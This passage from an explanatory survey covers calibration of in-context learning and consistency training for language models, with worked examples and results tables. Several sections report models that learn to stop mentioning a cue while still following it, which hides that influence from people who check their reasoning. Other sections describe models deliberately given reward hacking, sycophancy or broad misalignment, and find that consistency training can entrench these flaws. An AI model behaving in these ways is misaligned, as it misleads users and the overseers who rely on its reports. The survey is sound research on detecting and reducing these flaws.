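where ε is the increase in errors the developer will accept. A statistical test makes this hold for new queries with high probability, provided they come from the same mixture as the examples. The limit held in experiments with four Llama models on eight classification tasks. With ε at 5 percentage points, the method also used 53% fewer layers than an older procedure that gave no credit for good demonstrations.

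The guarantee limits the average increase in error across all prompts, not the increase on corrupted prompts alone. Suppose half of all prompts have good demonstrations, which lower the error rate by 20 points, and half have wrong ones, which raise it by 24. The average increase is 2 points, within the limit, but users with wrong demonstrations are much worse off than if they had given none. Wynn and colleagues report that the increase on corrupted prompts alone can exceed the limit.

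They also tested a question-answering model with documents in place of demonstrations. The model fell back on the answer it would give without the document for 3.0% of questions with misleading documents and 0.9% of those with helpful ones. The fallback was therefore more common when the document was misleading, but it was rare in both cases.

Reversed labels are a harder case for this method. The developer's labelled examples define what counts as an error, so a user's intentional reversal would count as harm unless those examples included some intentional reversals. In the experiments, unlike in the restaurant prompt, an instruction stated what each label meant, so demonstrations that contradicted it were fairly clearly wrong.

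### When most mail is not spam

Contextual calibration assumes that an unbiased model would give each label equal probability when the input is "N/A". *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) acknowledges that it and earlier work make the same assumption, and that labels are often far from equally common in realistic cases.

Suppose someone takes ten emails at random from an inbox and labels nine "not spam" and one "spam". The model assigns "not spam" a probability of 0.9 when the input is "N/A" and 0.8 when the input is a new email. Contextual calibration divides the new email's 0.8 by 0.9 and its 0.2 for "spam" by 0.1. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.31 for "not spam" and 0.69 for "spam", so the email goes to the spam folder.

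If nine in ten emails are legitimate, the original answer was right. This email's wording is 2.25 times as likely in spam as in legitimate mail, but legitimate mail is nine times as common. Calibration kept the evidence from the wording but discarded the base rate, which the user had supplied.

The remedy is to replace the model's prior with the true one instead of an even split:

corrected odds = model's odds × (true odds / odds for "N/A")

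*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) notes that this kind of adjustment follows directly from Bayes' rule when the true ratios are known. Suppose the model gave "not spam" a probability of 0.95 for the input "N/A", when the true share is 0.9. Correcting for the excess would lower the new email's odds of being "not spam" from 4:1 to about 1.9:1, so it would stay in the inbox.

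Batch calibration has the same weakness. For example, a batch of ten emails might contain nine legitimate ones and one spam. The log odds of "spam" are −3 for three of the legitimate emails, −2 for three, −1 for three, and +2 for the spam, so the model classifies all ten correctly. The average is −1.6, and subtracting it turns each −1 into +0.6, so three legitimate emails are now classified as spam. A balanced batch scored by a model biased towards "not spam" could also average −1.6, and the scores alone don't show which is the case.

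This may explain some of the losses that Zhou and colleagues report. Batch calibration lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy from 73.2% to 70.4% on a paraphrase test in which about two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases. They also describe a version that subtracts γ times the average and chooses γ using labelled examples. With PaLM 2-S, it raised accuracy on the same test from 68.6% to 74.3%. When there are two labels, γ can put the threshold almost anywhere, so choosing it with labelled examples from real use can restore the true base rate, but with more labels, one number can't correct each separately.

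Standard tests tend to hide the problem. Many have equal numbers of each label, and *Posterior Re-calibration for Imbalanced Datasets* (2020) shows that scores averaged over classes implicitly favour an equal split even when the data are imbalanced. A filter that wrongly flags many legitimate emails can do well on such a score.

Reordering or swapping parts of a prompt can separate some biases from the base rate. Moving Paris from option A to option B doesn't change which answer is right, so a preference that stays with the letter must be bias. A preference that changes with the order of exchangeable demonstrations is also bias. If the labels are invented words, swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt reveals a preference for either word. These edits keep the share of demonstrations in each class the same, so they preserve the base rate.

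They also can't show whether a preference for the majority label is a fault, because that depends on how the user chose the demonstrations. If nine out of ten emails in a random sample are legitimate, that is good evidence that most emails are, though a cautious reader who began with no idea of the share would estimate it at (9 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 83%. But if the user picked nine legitimate emails to illustrate nine tricky cases, the count isn't evidence of how common legitimate emails are.

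The table compares the methods for a prompt with fixed demonstrations and 1,000 queries.

| Method | Source of the estimate | Extra model calls | Keeps a real 90–10 split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Three empty texts | 3 | No |
| Domain-context calibration | 20 texts of random words from the task | 20 | No |
| Batch calibration | The queries themselves | None | No |
| Batch calibration with learned γ | Queries and labelled examples | One per labelled example | Yes for two labels, if the examples are representative |
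| Surprise calibration | Labelled examples | One per labelled example | It can, on the same condition |
| Correction for option position | A few questions with reordered options | One per reordering | Yes |
| Averaging over five orders | None needed | 4,000 | Yes, along with any majority-label bias |

Statistical methods can estimate a new base rate from unlabelled data, but they require information about how the classifier behaved under the old one. According to *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026), they also typically assume a batch of new cases and don't handle a rate that keeps changing, as the share of spam does. For a mail filter, it is simpler to label a hundred recent emails. If 90 are legitimate, the estimated share of legitimate mail is 90%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

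Calibration is safer for diagnosing label bias than for correcting it automatically. *TriCalRAG* (2026) uses contextual and batch calibration to check whether label bias explains why models that diagnose faults from computer logs give one answer far too often. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* also treats batch calibration as a way to locate a bias rather than a fix to deploy.

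### Free text and hidden probabilities

All the label corrections need a fixed list of answers and a probability for each. There is no such list for a reply to an unhappy customer. Zhao and colleagues handled short answers, such as the name of an airline, by calibrating only the first token, because the rest usually followed from it. This fails for longer replies, because "Thank you" can open either an apology or an excuse. It's also unclear what an unbiased reply to "N/A" would be.

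Saglam and Kalogerias offer an alternative that needs no list of answers. Before the model answers, their method makes small changes to the numerical representation of the prompt and keeps those that raise the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated outputs. Accuracy at checking whether a string follows a format rose from 7% to 17% for Llama 3.1-8B and from 17% to 36% for Qwen3-4B, but accuracy at looking up entries in a dictionary didn't improve. Since the method favours agreement with the demonstrations, it could also strengthen the influence of a wrong one. It also needs access to the prompt's representation, which commercial services rarely give.

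Many services also hide most of the label probabilities. A developer can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly, but with 20 answers, the estimate of a probability of 0.6 has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish it from the threshold of 0.7 in the restaurant example. About 400 answers would reduce the error to 2.5 points, at 400 times the cost of asking once. Models that reason before answering pose another problem, because the reasoning often determines the label before they write it. The final probability is then close to 1 whether or not a bias affected the reasoning.

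Sadrieh points out that developers have to repeat corrections of this kind for every new task, prompt or input. The corrections don't change the model, so its sensitivity returns when someone uses it without them.

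## Training a model to respond consistently

Consistency training changes a model's weights so that it responds similarly to prompts the developer considers equivalent. The developer usually pairs a clean prompt with an altered version containing something the model should ignore. The model's own response to the clean prompt is the target, so nobody has to supply the right answer.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The clean prompt asks "What is 2 + 2?" and offers two options, (A) 5 and (B) 4. The altered prompt adds a cue before the question: "I like answer A, but what do you think?" Suppose the model chooses A 5% of the time without the cue and 40% of the time with it. A developer can try to close this gap by training the model to match its answers, its internal states or how often it chooses A across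 the two prompts.

### Matching the answer

Bias-augmented consistency training, which James Chua and colleagues introduced, works on the output. Before training begins, the model answers the clean prompt, and this answer y becomes the target for the altered prompt. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log P(y | altered prompt)

In the example, y will usually be B. The model gives B a probability of 0.60 when it sees the cue, so the loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51. Raising the probability to 0.95 would reduce the loss to 0.05. About one time in 20, the model will answer A to the clean prompt, and training will then push it towards the wrong answer. Averaged over many such targets, the loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 0.95 with the cue, the same as without the cue, so the method trains the model to match its original probabilities rather than to always give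 one answer.

The loss covers every token of the target, so a longer response that reaches the same answer in different words still counts as a deviation.

Irpan and colleagues argue that it is better to train a model on its own freshly generated answers than on a fixed collection of good answers, which can come from a weaker model or reflect guidelines that the developer has since changed. When they trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own answers, it scored 89.1%. Older answers did not consistently produce worse results in their experiments on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

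### Matching the internal state

Irpan and colleagues also introduced activation consistency training, which compares what happens inside the model as it reads the two prompts. At each layer l and position t, the model represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The loss is

loss = average over l and t of ‖h(altered) − h(clean)‖²

where the clean states come from the model before training and stay fixed. If a state had only two numbers, (1.0, 2.0) for the clean prompt and (1.5, 1.0) for the altered one, the squared distance would be 0.5² + 1.0², or 1.25. Training reduces this distance without using any answer at all.

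The comparison covers only the text that both prompts share at the end. In the example, that is the whole question, because the cue comes first. If the cue came last, there would be almost nothing to compare. Irpan and colleagues tried matching every position, but training became unstable.

The researchers first checked that matching internal states could help a model resist a user's wrong suggestion. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on prompts containing such a suggestion and overwrote its internal states with those from the same prompts without it. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting the states in only one layer raised the rate to 65%.

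The table shows how often five models avoided a user's wrong suggestion on MMLU questions, before and after each kind of training.

| Model | Before training | Matching answers | Matching states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

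The Gemma models improved by about 10 to 15 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, and its gain from matching states was too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy on the unaltered questions stayed within 2.5 points of its starting value for every model, so the training didn't simply trade knowledge for consistency.

The two methods produce similar results but change the model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, training on answers moved the internal states for the two prompts further apart, even as the answers came to agree.

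### Matching how often the model follows a cue

Target responses written without the cue never mention it. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that a model trained on such targets may learn to stop mentioning a cue while still following it. Anyone checking the model's written reasoning would then lose a useful warning that the cue had influenced the response.

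Their alternative, rate-matching consistency training, compares only how often the model follows the cue. The model answers each prompt many times. Let p be the share of responses that follow the cue in the altered prompt, and p₀ the share that give the same answer to the clean one. T is 1 for a response that follows the cue and 0 for any other. Each response to the altered prompt receives the reward

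reward = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

With rates of 40% and 5%, choosing A earns −0.35 × 0.60, or −0.21, and choosing B earns −0.35 × −0.40, or +0.14. Reinforcement learning makes responses with higher rewards more likely, so the rate of choosing A falls. Once the two rates are equal, every reward is zero. The formula ignores the rest of the response, including whether it mentions the cue.

Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to resist one cue, an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested the models with that cue and five others, including a set of demonstrations with wrong answers. Answer matching worked better than rate matching on the cue used in training. On the other five, the two methods did equally well with Llama, but only rate matching reduced the average across those cues for gpt-oss-20b.

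In responses where a cue had changed the answer, answer matching made the models mention the cue much less often. Rate matching did not significantly reduce mentions of any of the five new cues, though gpt-oss-20b did mention the training cue less often.

The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, and no model got more than 18% of them right without a cue. Each model answered each version only once, so some of the changed answers must be due to random variation, as Imran and colleagues acknowledge. The method needs little data but a lot of computation. It used 64 questions, each with two prompts and 128 responses per prompt, for a total of 16,384 responses. Matching answers used 2,048 questions, with one target for each.

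### Rewarding balance without rewarding evasion

Rewards can also cover tone and helpfulness, which are harder to score than a choice between A and B. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, trained Qwen3-14B to treat opposing political topics alike, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A model could appear balanced by hedging on everything, the useless kind of consistency that Pres and colleagues warned about. For prompts that train balance, the reward is therefore a product:

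reward = balance × helpfulness

An evasive answer earns little however balanced it is. A second set of prompts rewards helpfulness alone.

An AI judge then compared the model's answers to opposing requests. The model's score for consistent tone and framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for consistency and 76.3% for helpfulness. On a separate benchmark of paired political requests, Qwen3-14B improved from 82% to 98%.

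The training scores one response at a time, despite the name. A judge places each response between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer and gives the most credit for the midpoint. Phan and colleagues note that lopsided samples teach the model a lopsided standard of balance. Opposing topics are also not equivalent, unlike two orders of the same demonstrations. If the evidence for one of two policies is weaker, an accurate answer would be more critical of that policy.

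### Where the effect stops

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) adds a variant that matches attention patterns. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares this variant with the three methods above, using the same 1,213 questions and two models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. All four methods made both models follow a user's wrong suggestion less often.

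However, the effect depended on where the suggestion appeared. In training, it always came before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt instead, matching states and matching attention reduced how much either model followed it by less than a tenth, and matching answers made Llama follow it slightly more than before. The training seems to have taught the models to discount a suggestion in a particular place. By analogy, a developer who wants a model to discount a mislabelled demonstration should vary the mistake's position during training. When Gupta and colleagues varied the suggestion's position in training, matching answers also worked at the end of the prompt, but in Llama it lost half its effect on suggestions at the start.

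In Llama, the effect of rate matching depended less on the cue's position than that of the other methods. In Gemma, its apparent robustness to position came largely from a bias towards answering D. After training, Gemma answered D to 54% of the questions that had no cue, and a model that often answers D will seem to resist any cue that names another letter. With a stricter count that allowed for this bias, rate matching removed only 10% of the cue following when the cue was at the end of the prompt.

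The training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones, so it also didn't teach the models to judge suggestions. This is unsurprising, because the training target was the answer the model would have given without any suggestion.

Some of the benefit was unrelated to the cues. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned the models only on their own answers to clean prompts. In Gemma, this reduced cue following on the main test two thirds as much as matching answers did. In Llama, it made cue following worse. A study that compares a model only before and after consistency training can't separate the effect of this fine-tuning from the effect of training on altered prompts.

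### Training on many wordings

A developer can also vary the prompts during training without changing the loss. Symbol tuning, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes a model on demonstrations with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar". This trains equivariance, and the tuned models also became much better at following reversed labels.

More commonly, developers train on several wordings of each instruction. Sadrieh compared ways of doing this on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, then tested the models on 11 datasets covering types of task not used in training.

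Suppose a model answers question 1 correctly with wording A but not with wording B, and question 2 correctly with B but not with A. Each wording scores 50%, so neither looks better, yet every answer depends on the wording. Sadrieh measures this interaction as

interaction = 1 − (gap between the best and worst wording overall) / (average gap for each question)

In the example, it is 1 − 0/1, or 100%. Across the models and datasets, it averaged 54%, so someone who compared only the overall scores of the wordings would miss more than half of the variability. It also means that choosing a single best wording could not remove the problem.

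Different wordings also pull the model in different directions during training. Each one produces a gradient, which gives the size and direction of the change to each weight that would reduce the loss. In the smaller Llama model, at least two wordings called for opposite changes to 57% of the weights. Ordinary training averages the gradients, so these changes partly cancel. Sadrieh's method Prompt-TIES merges them differently:

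1. For each wording, it sets the smallest 20% of the changes to zero.
2. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes and notes whether the total is positive or negative.
3. It averages only the changes with that sign.

If three wordings give changes of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.3, the ordinary average is 0.2. Prompt-TIES drops the negative change and averages the other two to get 0.45. A variant, Prompt-DARE, drops changes at random as its first step instead.

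On the two smaller models, merging gradients nearly halved the variance between wordings for individual questions. Accuracy fell slightly overall, because one of the models became less accurate. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-weight models, which already varied much less between wordings and in which Sadrieh trained only a small set of added weights. Shuffling all the wordings together gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models but did little to improve consistency.

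The variance measure excludes questions that a model gets wrong with every wording. This avoids rewarding consistent failure, but it also excludes questions on which training has made the model consistently wrong. Sadrieh looked at six questions on which one model's answers were especially variable after ordinary training. Prompt-TIES made the answers to four of them agree across all wordings, but for at least one of those four, every answer was wrong.

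Sadrieh also tested two methods that add a consistency loss. PPCL penalises the model when different wordings of a question produce different answer probabilities. CoIN makes the model's internal states more similar for different wordings of one question and less similar for different questions. PPCL did best on every measure with the larger Llama model, but with both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single wording. CoIN's results varied less between models, but simpler methods usually matched or beat it.

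Sadrieh traces both failures to a lack of transfer. PPCL produced agreement on the kinds of task used in training, but not on new tasks. Its loss also compares probabilities while supplying the correct answer one token at a time. If two wordings would lead the model to start its answer differently, the loss supplies the correct first token before comparing the second, so it misses how far the full answers would diverge. CoIN compares internal states at the end of the answer, so it aligns what the model represents once it already has the answer, whereas in use the model has to start from the prompt alone.

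### Training on the hardest order

Training can also target the effect of demonstration order. Part of this effect comes from the reader heads that Gao and Gao traced. The heads' attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first demonstration to the last, which gives the last about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first, all else being equal.

The obvious remedy is to shuffle the demonstrations during training, but random orders may seldom include the ones that cause trouble. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PEARL*, search for those orders instead. Their objective is

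minimise over weights: the highest loss that any order produces

A small second network generates an order of examples that should be difficult for the model, and the model trains on the examples in that order. The two keep adapting to each other during training. The developer discards the second network afterward, so using the model takes no extra computation.

They compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning, shuffling, and InfoAC, an earlier method from *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) that fine-tunes a model for consistency across orders. The table gives Llama 3 8B's scores on four tasks not in the training data. A score measures how closely an answer matches the reference answer, and the worst order is the one that scores lowest on each question.

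| Training method | Two demonstrations: average | Two: worst order | Four demonstrations: average | Four: worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.3 | 49.4 | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| Shuffling | 57.5 | 48.6 | 57.7 | 31.8 |
| InfoAC | 55.7 | 47.6 | 58.6 | 33.0 |
| PEARL | 62.9 | 56.4 | 63.1 | 39.6 |

PEARL had the best average score and the best worst-case score, while shuffling barely helped. Worst-case scores fall as demonstrations are added, partly because four demonstrations can be ordered in 24 ways and two in only 2. PEARL made the model better in difficult orders but did not make it invariant to order. With four demonstrations, the gap between the average and the worst order was 23.5 points, compared with 29.1 for ordinary fine-tuning.

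### When the model already behaves badly

All methods that copy a model's own behaviour assume the behaviour is worth copying. If a model agreed with a user's mistake 90% of the time even on the clean prompt, matching its behaviour on the two prompts would preserve the fault. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only the clean prompts that the model had refused.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested what happens without such a safeguard. The researchers deliberately introduced flaws into 108 models by fine-tuning them on small sets of bad examples, then applied seven consistency methods. In two, the developer matches answers or internal states, as above. In the other five, the model writes new answers to a set of prompts, and these become the labels for further fine-tuning. One of the five keeps the most probable of three answers,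 and another asks the model to improve its first draft.

The models had four kinds of flaw. Some exploited loopholes in how a task was scored, which is known as reward hacking. Others gave harmful advice on many subjects after training on one narrow subject. A third group judged restaurant reviews by a misleading cue, such as a mention of the ambiance. The fourth group was sycophantic, confirming users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

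The second column of the table combines all seven methods. The last two columns give the average change in how often the flaw appeared, in percentage points.

| Flaw | Runs in which the flaw became less common | Matching answers | Matching states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Misleading sign | 50% | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

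Consistency training therefore mostly reduced reward hacking and broad misalignment but increased sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that reward hacking is brittle because it takes many forms that don't reinforce one another, whereas agreeing with the user is a single stable habit. When they compared the labels that an 8-billion-weight and a 70-billion-weight model wrote for the same prompts, the labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This fits their explanation, though differences between two models are only indirect evidence of how stable a habit is within one.

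They also derive a condition for methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score s. Let

η(s) = P(answer shows the flaw | score = s)

If η never falls as the score rises, selection can't make the flaw less common, and generating more answers can only keep the flaw's frequency the same or increase it. If η never rises with the score, the reverse is true.

Suppose half of a model's answers have a high score, and 60% of those are sycophantic, compared with 20% of the low-scoring half. A random answer is then sycophantic 40% of the time. If the model writes three answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the probability that at least one has a high score is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. The kept answer is therefore sycophantic with probability 0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.2, or 55%. If the sycophancy rate η were 40% at every score, the kept answer would still be sycophantic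 40% of the time.

In most of the experiments, η varied little, usually by less than ten percentage points, so selection should have had little effect. Africa and Mani removed selection by generating only one answer per prompt. With two of the methods, reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B still fell by 17 and 22 points, at least as much as with several answers. They conclude that the labelling step causes most of the change. The labels as a whole differ from what the model would ordinarily produce, and fine-tuning on them shifts its behaviour whichever answers the method selects.

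A further control supports this conclusion for reward hacking but not for sycophancy. Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on a single answer per prompt, generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, with no scoring or revision. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average, while sycophancy fell by only 0.7. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when the method kept the most probable of several answers and by 7.8 when the model revised its draft. Scoring and revision therefore seem to affect sycophancy, although the difference from the control was statistically significant for only one of the methods.

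Irpan and colleagues saw sycophancy fall because they started with models that usually answered well without a cue. The flawed models were already sycophantic, so they supplied sycophantic targets. Instruction tuning also made a large difference. Across the labelling methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models but fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned versions, which are closer to the assistants people use.

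Artificial flaws may also behave differently from those that arise in ordinary training. Africa and Mani's sycophantic models learned from examples in which the user was always right, so they may have picked up a simpler habit than an assistant that has learned to please people. Any further fine-tuning may also easily disturb a flaw that came from a short round of fine-tuning, which could make consistency training look better at removing reward hacking than it would be in practice. Africa and Mani did not test models that conceal bad aims, but they expect such behaviour to be coherent, like sycophancy, and consistency training tended to strengthen coherent behaviour.

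## Whether consistency costs responsiveness to the user

An assistant is responsive if it changes its answer when the user's intent or the evidence has changed, and consistent if it keeps its answer when neither has. A perfect assistant would be both, but training that strengthens one quality may weaken the other.

### The argument for a trade-off

The case against consistency training has four steps:

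- To train a model for consistency, someone has to decide which prompts are equivalent.
- That person sees the text of the prompts but not what the user intended.
- Some prompts that look equivalent come from users who want different things.
- Training on these pairs therefore teaches the model to ignore real signals of intent.

A program that pairs any two prompts containing the same examples would miss cases where the user changed the rule in the last example. A model trained on many such pairs would learn to give the user's latest example no special weight.

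Someone almost certainly has to judge which inputs are equivalent. Even methods that need no training, such as averaging over several orders, rely on the assumption that the order means nothing.

The point about text and intent is weaker than it looks, because the model has only the text to go on too. If the conversation doesn't show whether a user has changed the rule or made a slip, no assistant could treat the two cases differently, so there is no such ability for training to remove. The model loses something only if the text contains a clue that the person judging the pairs missed. Order can be such a clue, because if there is even a small chance that the rule has changed, the latest examples are better evidence of the current rule than earlier ones.

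The person who builds the training pairs sometimes has information the model lacks. In the sycophancy training that Irpan and colleagues used, the user in each altered prompt prefers an answer that the researchers know to be wrong. Unless the model can already answer the question correctly, it can't distinguish these users from users who are right, so it may learn to give both less weight. Gupta and colleagues found that their training had this effect, reducing the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones.

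How many pairs differ in intent depends on the edit. If a user has said that the rows of a spreadsheet are in random order, reordering them almost never changes the intent. Paraphrasing is more likely to change it. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) produced paraphrases by translating questions through a series of languages and back into English. A language model then filtered the results, and people checked that the paraphrases largely kept their meaning, but Kunievsky and Evans warn that small changes in framing or implied assumptions may remain.

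Consistency training can do harm in two ways: the training pairs may include prompts wrongly judged equivalent, or the model may apply a correct lesson too widely. A model loses nothing by answering two truly equivalent prompts alike, but training on such pairs also affects other prompts. For example, "ignore the order of rows that are in random order" and "ignore the order of everything" can fit the same training pairs equally well, and a model may learn either. Whether developers can prevent a model from learning the broader rule remains in dispute.

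### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

Image recognition researchers met this problem before anyone applied consistency training to language models. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied programs that read handwritten digits. An attacker can fool such a program with changes so slight that people still see the same digit. The usual defence is to train the program to give the same answer for every image within a set distance of the original, such as every image in which no pixel's brightness has changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

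Let f(x) be the program's answer for an image x, O(x) the answer people would give, and x* an altered image within the permitted distance. The defence is meant to prevent excessive sensitivity:

f(x*) ≠ f(x) although O(x*) = O(x)

It can cause excessive invariance instead:

f(x*) = f(x) although O(x*) ≠ O(x)

In a study by Tramèr and colleagues, one of the researchers edited 50 images of digits by hand, staying within the limit of 0.4. For 88% of them, at least 70% of human judges agreed on a new digit. The team then tested a program mathematically guaranteed to be at least 87% accurate under any change within that limit. It agreed with the judges on 12% of the edited images. The proof was valid, but it rested on a definition of accuracy in which the original digit stayed correct after every permitted change.

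A limit of 0.4 treats some different digits as equivalent, so this failure is consistent with the reply that wrongly judged pairs cause the harm. However, programs trained with limits below 0.1 also missed more of the meaningful changes than an undefended program did. Changes that small can seldom turn one digit into another, so these programs had probably learned correctly to ignore small changes but applied that lesson too widely.

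Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a better measure of distance is as hard as reading the digits perfectly. The measure would have to place every 3 closer to a given 3 than any other digit is, so anyone who had it could read any image by finding the nearest labelled example. By analogy, someone who could always tell whether two prompts call for the same answer would already have solved the problem of reading users' intent. Pres and colleagues argue that comparing two responses is easier than writing them, but the difficulty here lies in comparing the prompts.

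A developer can avoid the general problem by using only edits that are certain not to change the correct answer. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by also rotating and shifting the training images slightly, which never changes the digit. The programs' labels for the altered images then matched people's labels more often, though still less often than the undefended program's did.

Excessive invariance has been traced to gaps in the training data. In the standard collection of digit images, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and a model can rely on it without penalty because no image in the collection would expose the mistake. Training prompts can have the same kind of gap. If none of them contains a correction, a model loses nothing during training by ignoring corrections.

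### Measuring both kinds of change

A researcher can detect this problem by measuring how often a model changes its answer when the prompts are equivalent and how often it does so when the user's intent has changed. The table gives invented results for a model before and after consistency training.

| | Equivalent pairs | Intent-changing pairs | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 90% | 2.12 |
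| After training | 5% | 60% | 1.90 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two situations apart from how readily the observer reacts. The formula is

d′ = z(rate on intent-changing pairs) − z(rate on equivalent pairs)

where z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the centre of a normal curve. Before training, d′ is 1.282 + 0.842, or 2.12. Afterwards it is 0.253 + 1.645, or 1.90.

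The theory assumes that each edit gives the model some evidence that the user wants something different, and that the model changes its answer if this evidence passes a threshold. If only the threshold had risen, until the model changed its answer on 5% of equivalent pairs, it would still have changed its answer on 68% of intent-changing pairs. The model in the table did so on only 60%. Most of its lost responsiveness therefore comes from a higher threshold, and the rest from a slightly worse ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart. A report that gave only the fall from 20% to 5% on equivalent pairs would omit this loss and make the result look like a clear success.

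Whether the trained model is more useful depends on how often users change their minds. If one edit in ten changes the intent, training lowers the share of wrong reactions from 19% to 8.5%. If half the edits do, training raises it from 15% to 22.5%. The two models are equally useful when a third of the edits change the intent, assuming both kinds of error are equally bad.

A small test can't establish a difference in d′ of this size. With 200 separate pairs of each kind before and after training, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.23, slightly more than the difference itself. With 2,000, it would be about 0.07.

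For answers that are numbers, Kunievsky and Evans measure the same two qualities by dividing up the variance of a model's responses:

share due to intent + share due to wording + remaining share = 1

One study used 24 estimation questions on subjects such as travel and personal finance, with 12 versions of each question that differed in intent and ten wordings of each version. Five Llama and Gemma models were then asked for 25 answers to each prompt. Differences in intent explained about 20% of the variance for the two smallest models and about 50% for the three larger ones. The larger models also reacted more to wording.

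A researcher who looked only at wording would therefore have preferred the small models. Much of their steadiness came from hardly reacting to anything in the request, and most of the variation in their answers was random. The finding covers one kind of question and five outdated models, but it shows why a low rate of unwanted change is poor evidence of understanding.

### Models that stop accepting corrections

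Research on sycophancy provides the most direct evidence, because several studies have measured how often real models resist wrong arguments and how often they accept right ones. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that a model trained only to resist wrong arguments lost its ability to accept right ones. Training a model to do both gave the best overall accuracy.

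*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar result. The test used 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly. A simulated user suggested the right answer but admitted to being unsure. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections, while models trained with a method that targeted their reasoning accepted 64.8% to 79.6%. The corrections were true, but the user gave no reason to believe them, so rejecting them wasn't necessarily unreasonable.

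Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, avoid this difficulty by giving the model evidence. If the model's first answer is right, the user objects without giving a reason, and a change to a wrong answer counts as unsupported yielding. If the first answer is wrong, the model gets a reference note supporting the right one, and a correction counts as rational updating. For example, a model that credits a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky should change its answer when a note attributes the piece to Max Bruch.

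They trained four small models in several ways. The table shows the percentage-point changes in Llama-3.1-8B's results on two sets of questions. EX-FEVER asks whether claims are true, and PopQA asks about little-known people and works. In the last column, the user presents the content of the note as a personal opinion.

| Training and questions | Unsupported yielding | Updating on a note | Updating on the user's version |
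|---|---|---|---|
| Resist pressure, EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Resist pressure and accept evidence, EX-FEVER | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Resist pressure, PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Resist pressure and accept evidence, PopQA | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

On EX-FEVER, training the model only to resist pressure reduced good corrections by more percentage points than it reduced bad ones. Adding examples in which the model should change its answer removed this damage and kept most of the benefit. On PopQA, training only to resist pressure did no such damage. The trade-off is evidently a common but not inevitable result of one-sided training.

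Training on both kinds of example failed to improve both behaviours on one of the four sets of questions with Llama-3.1-8B, and on three with Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B seldom yielded to pressure even before this training, so it had little room to improve.

The two behaviours may be hard to separate because they share parts of the model. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour on one set of questions. Depending on the model, between 32 and 45 of the 50 were the same for both behaviours.

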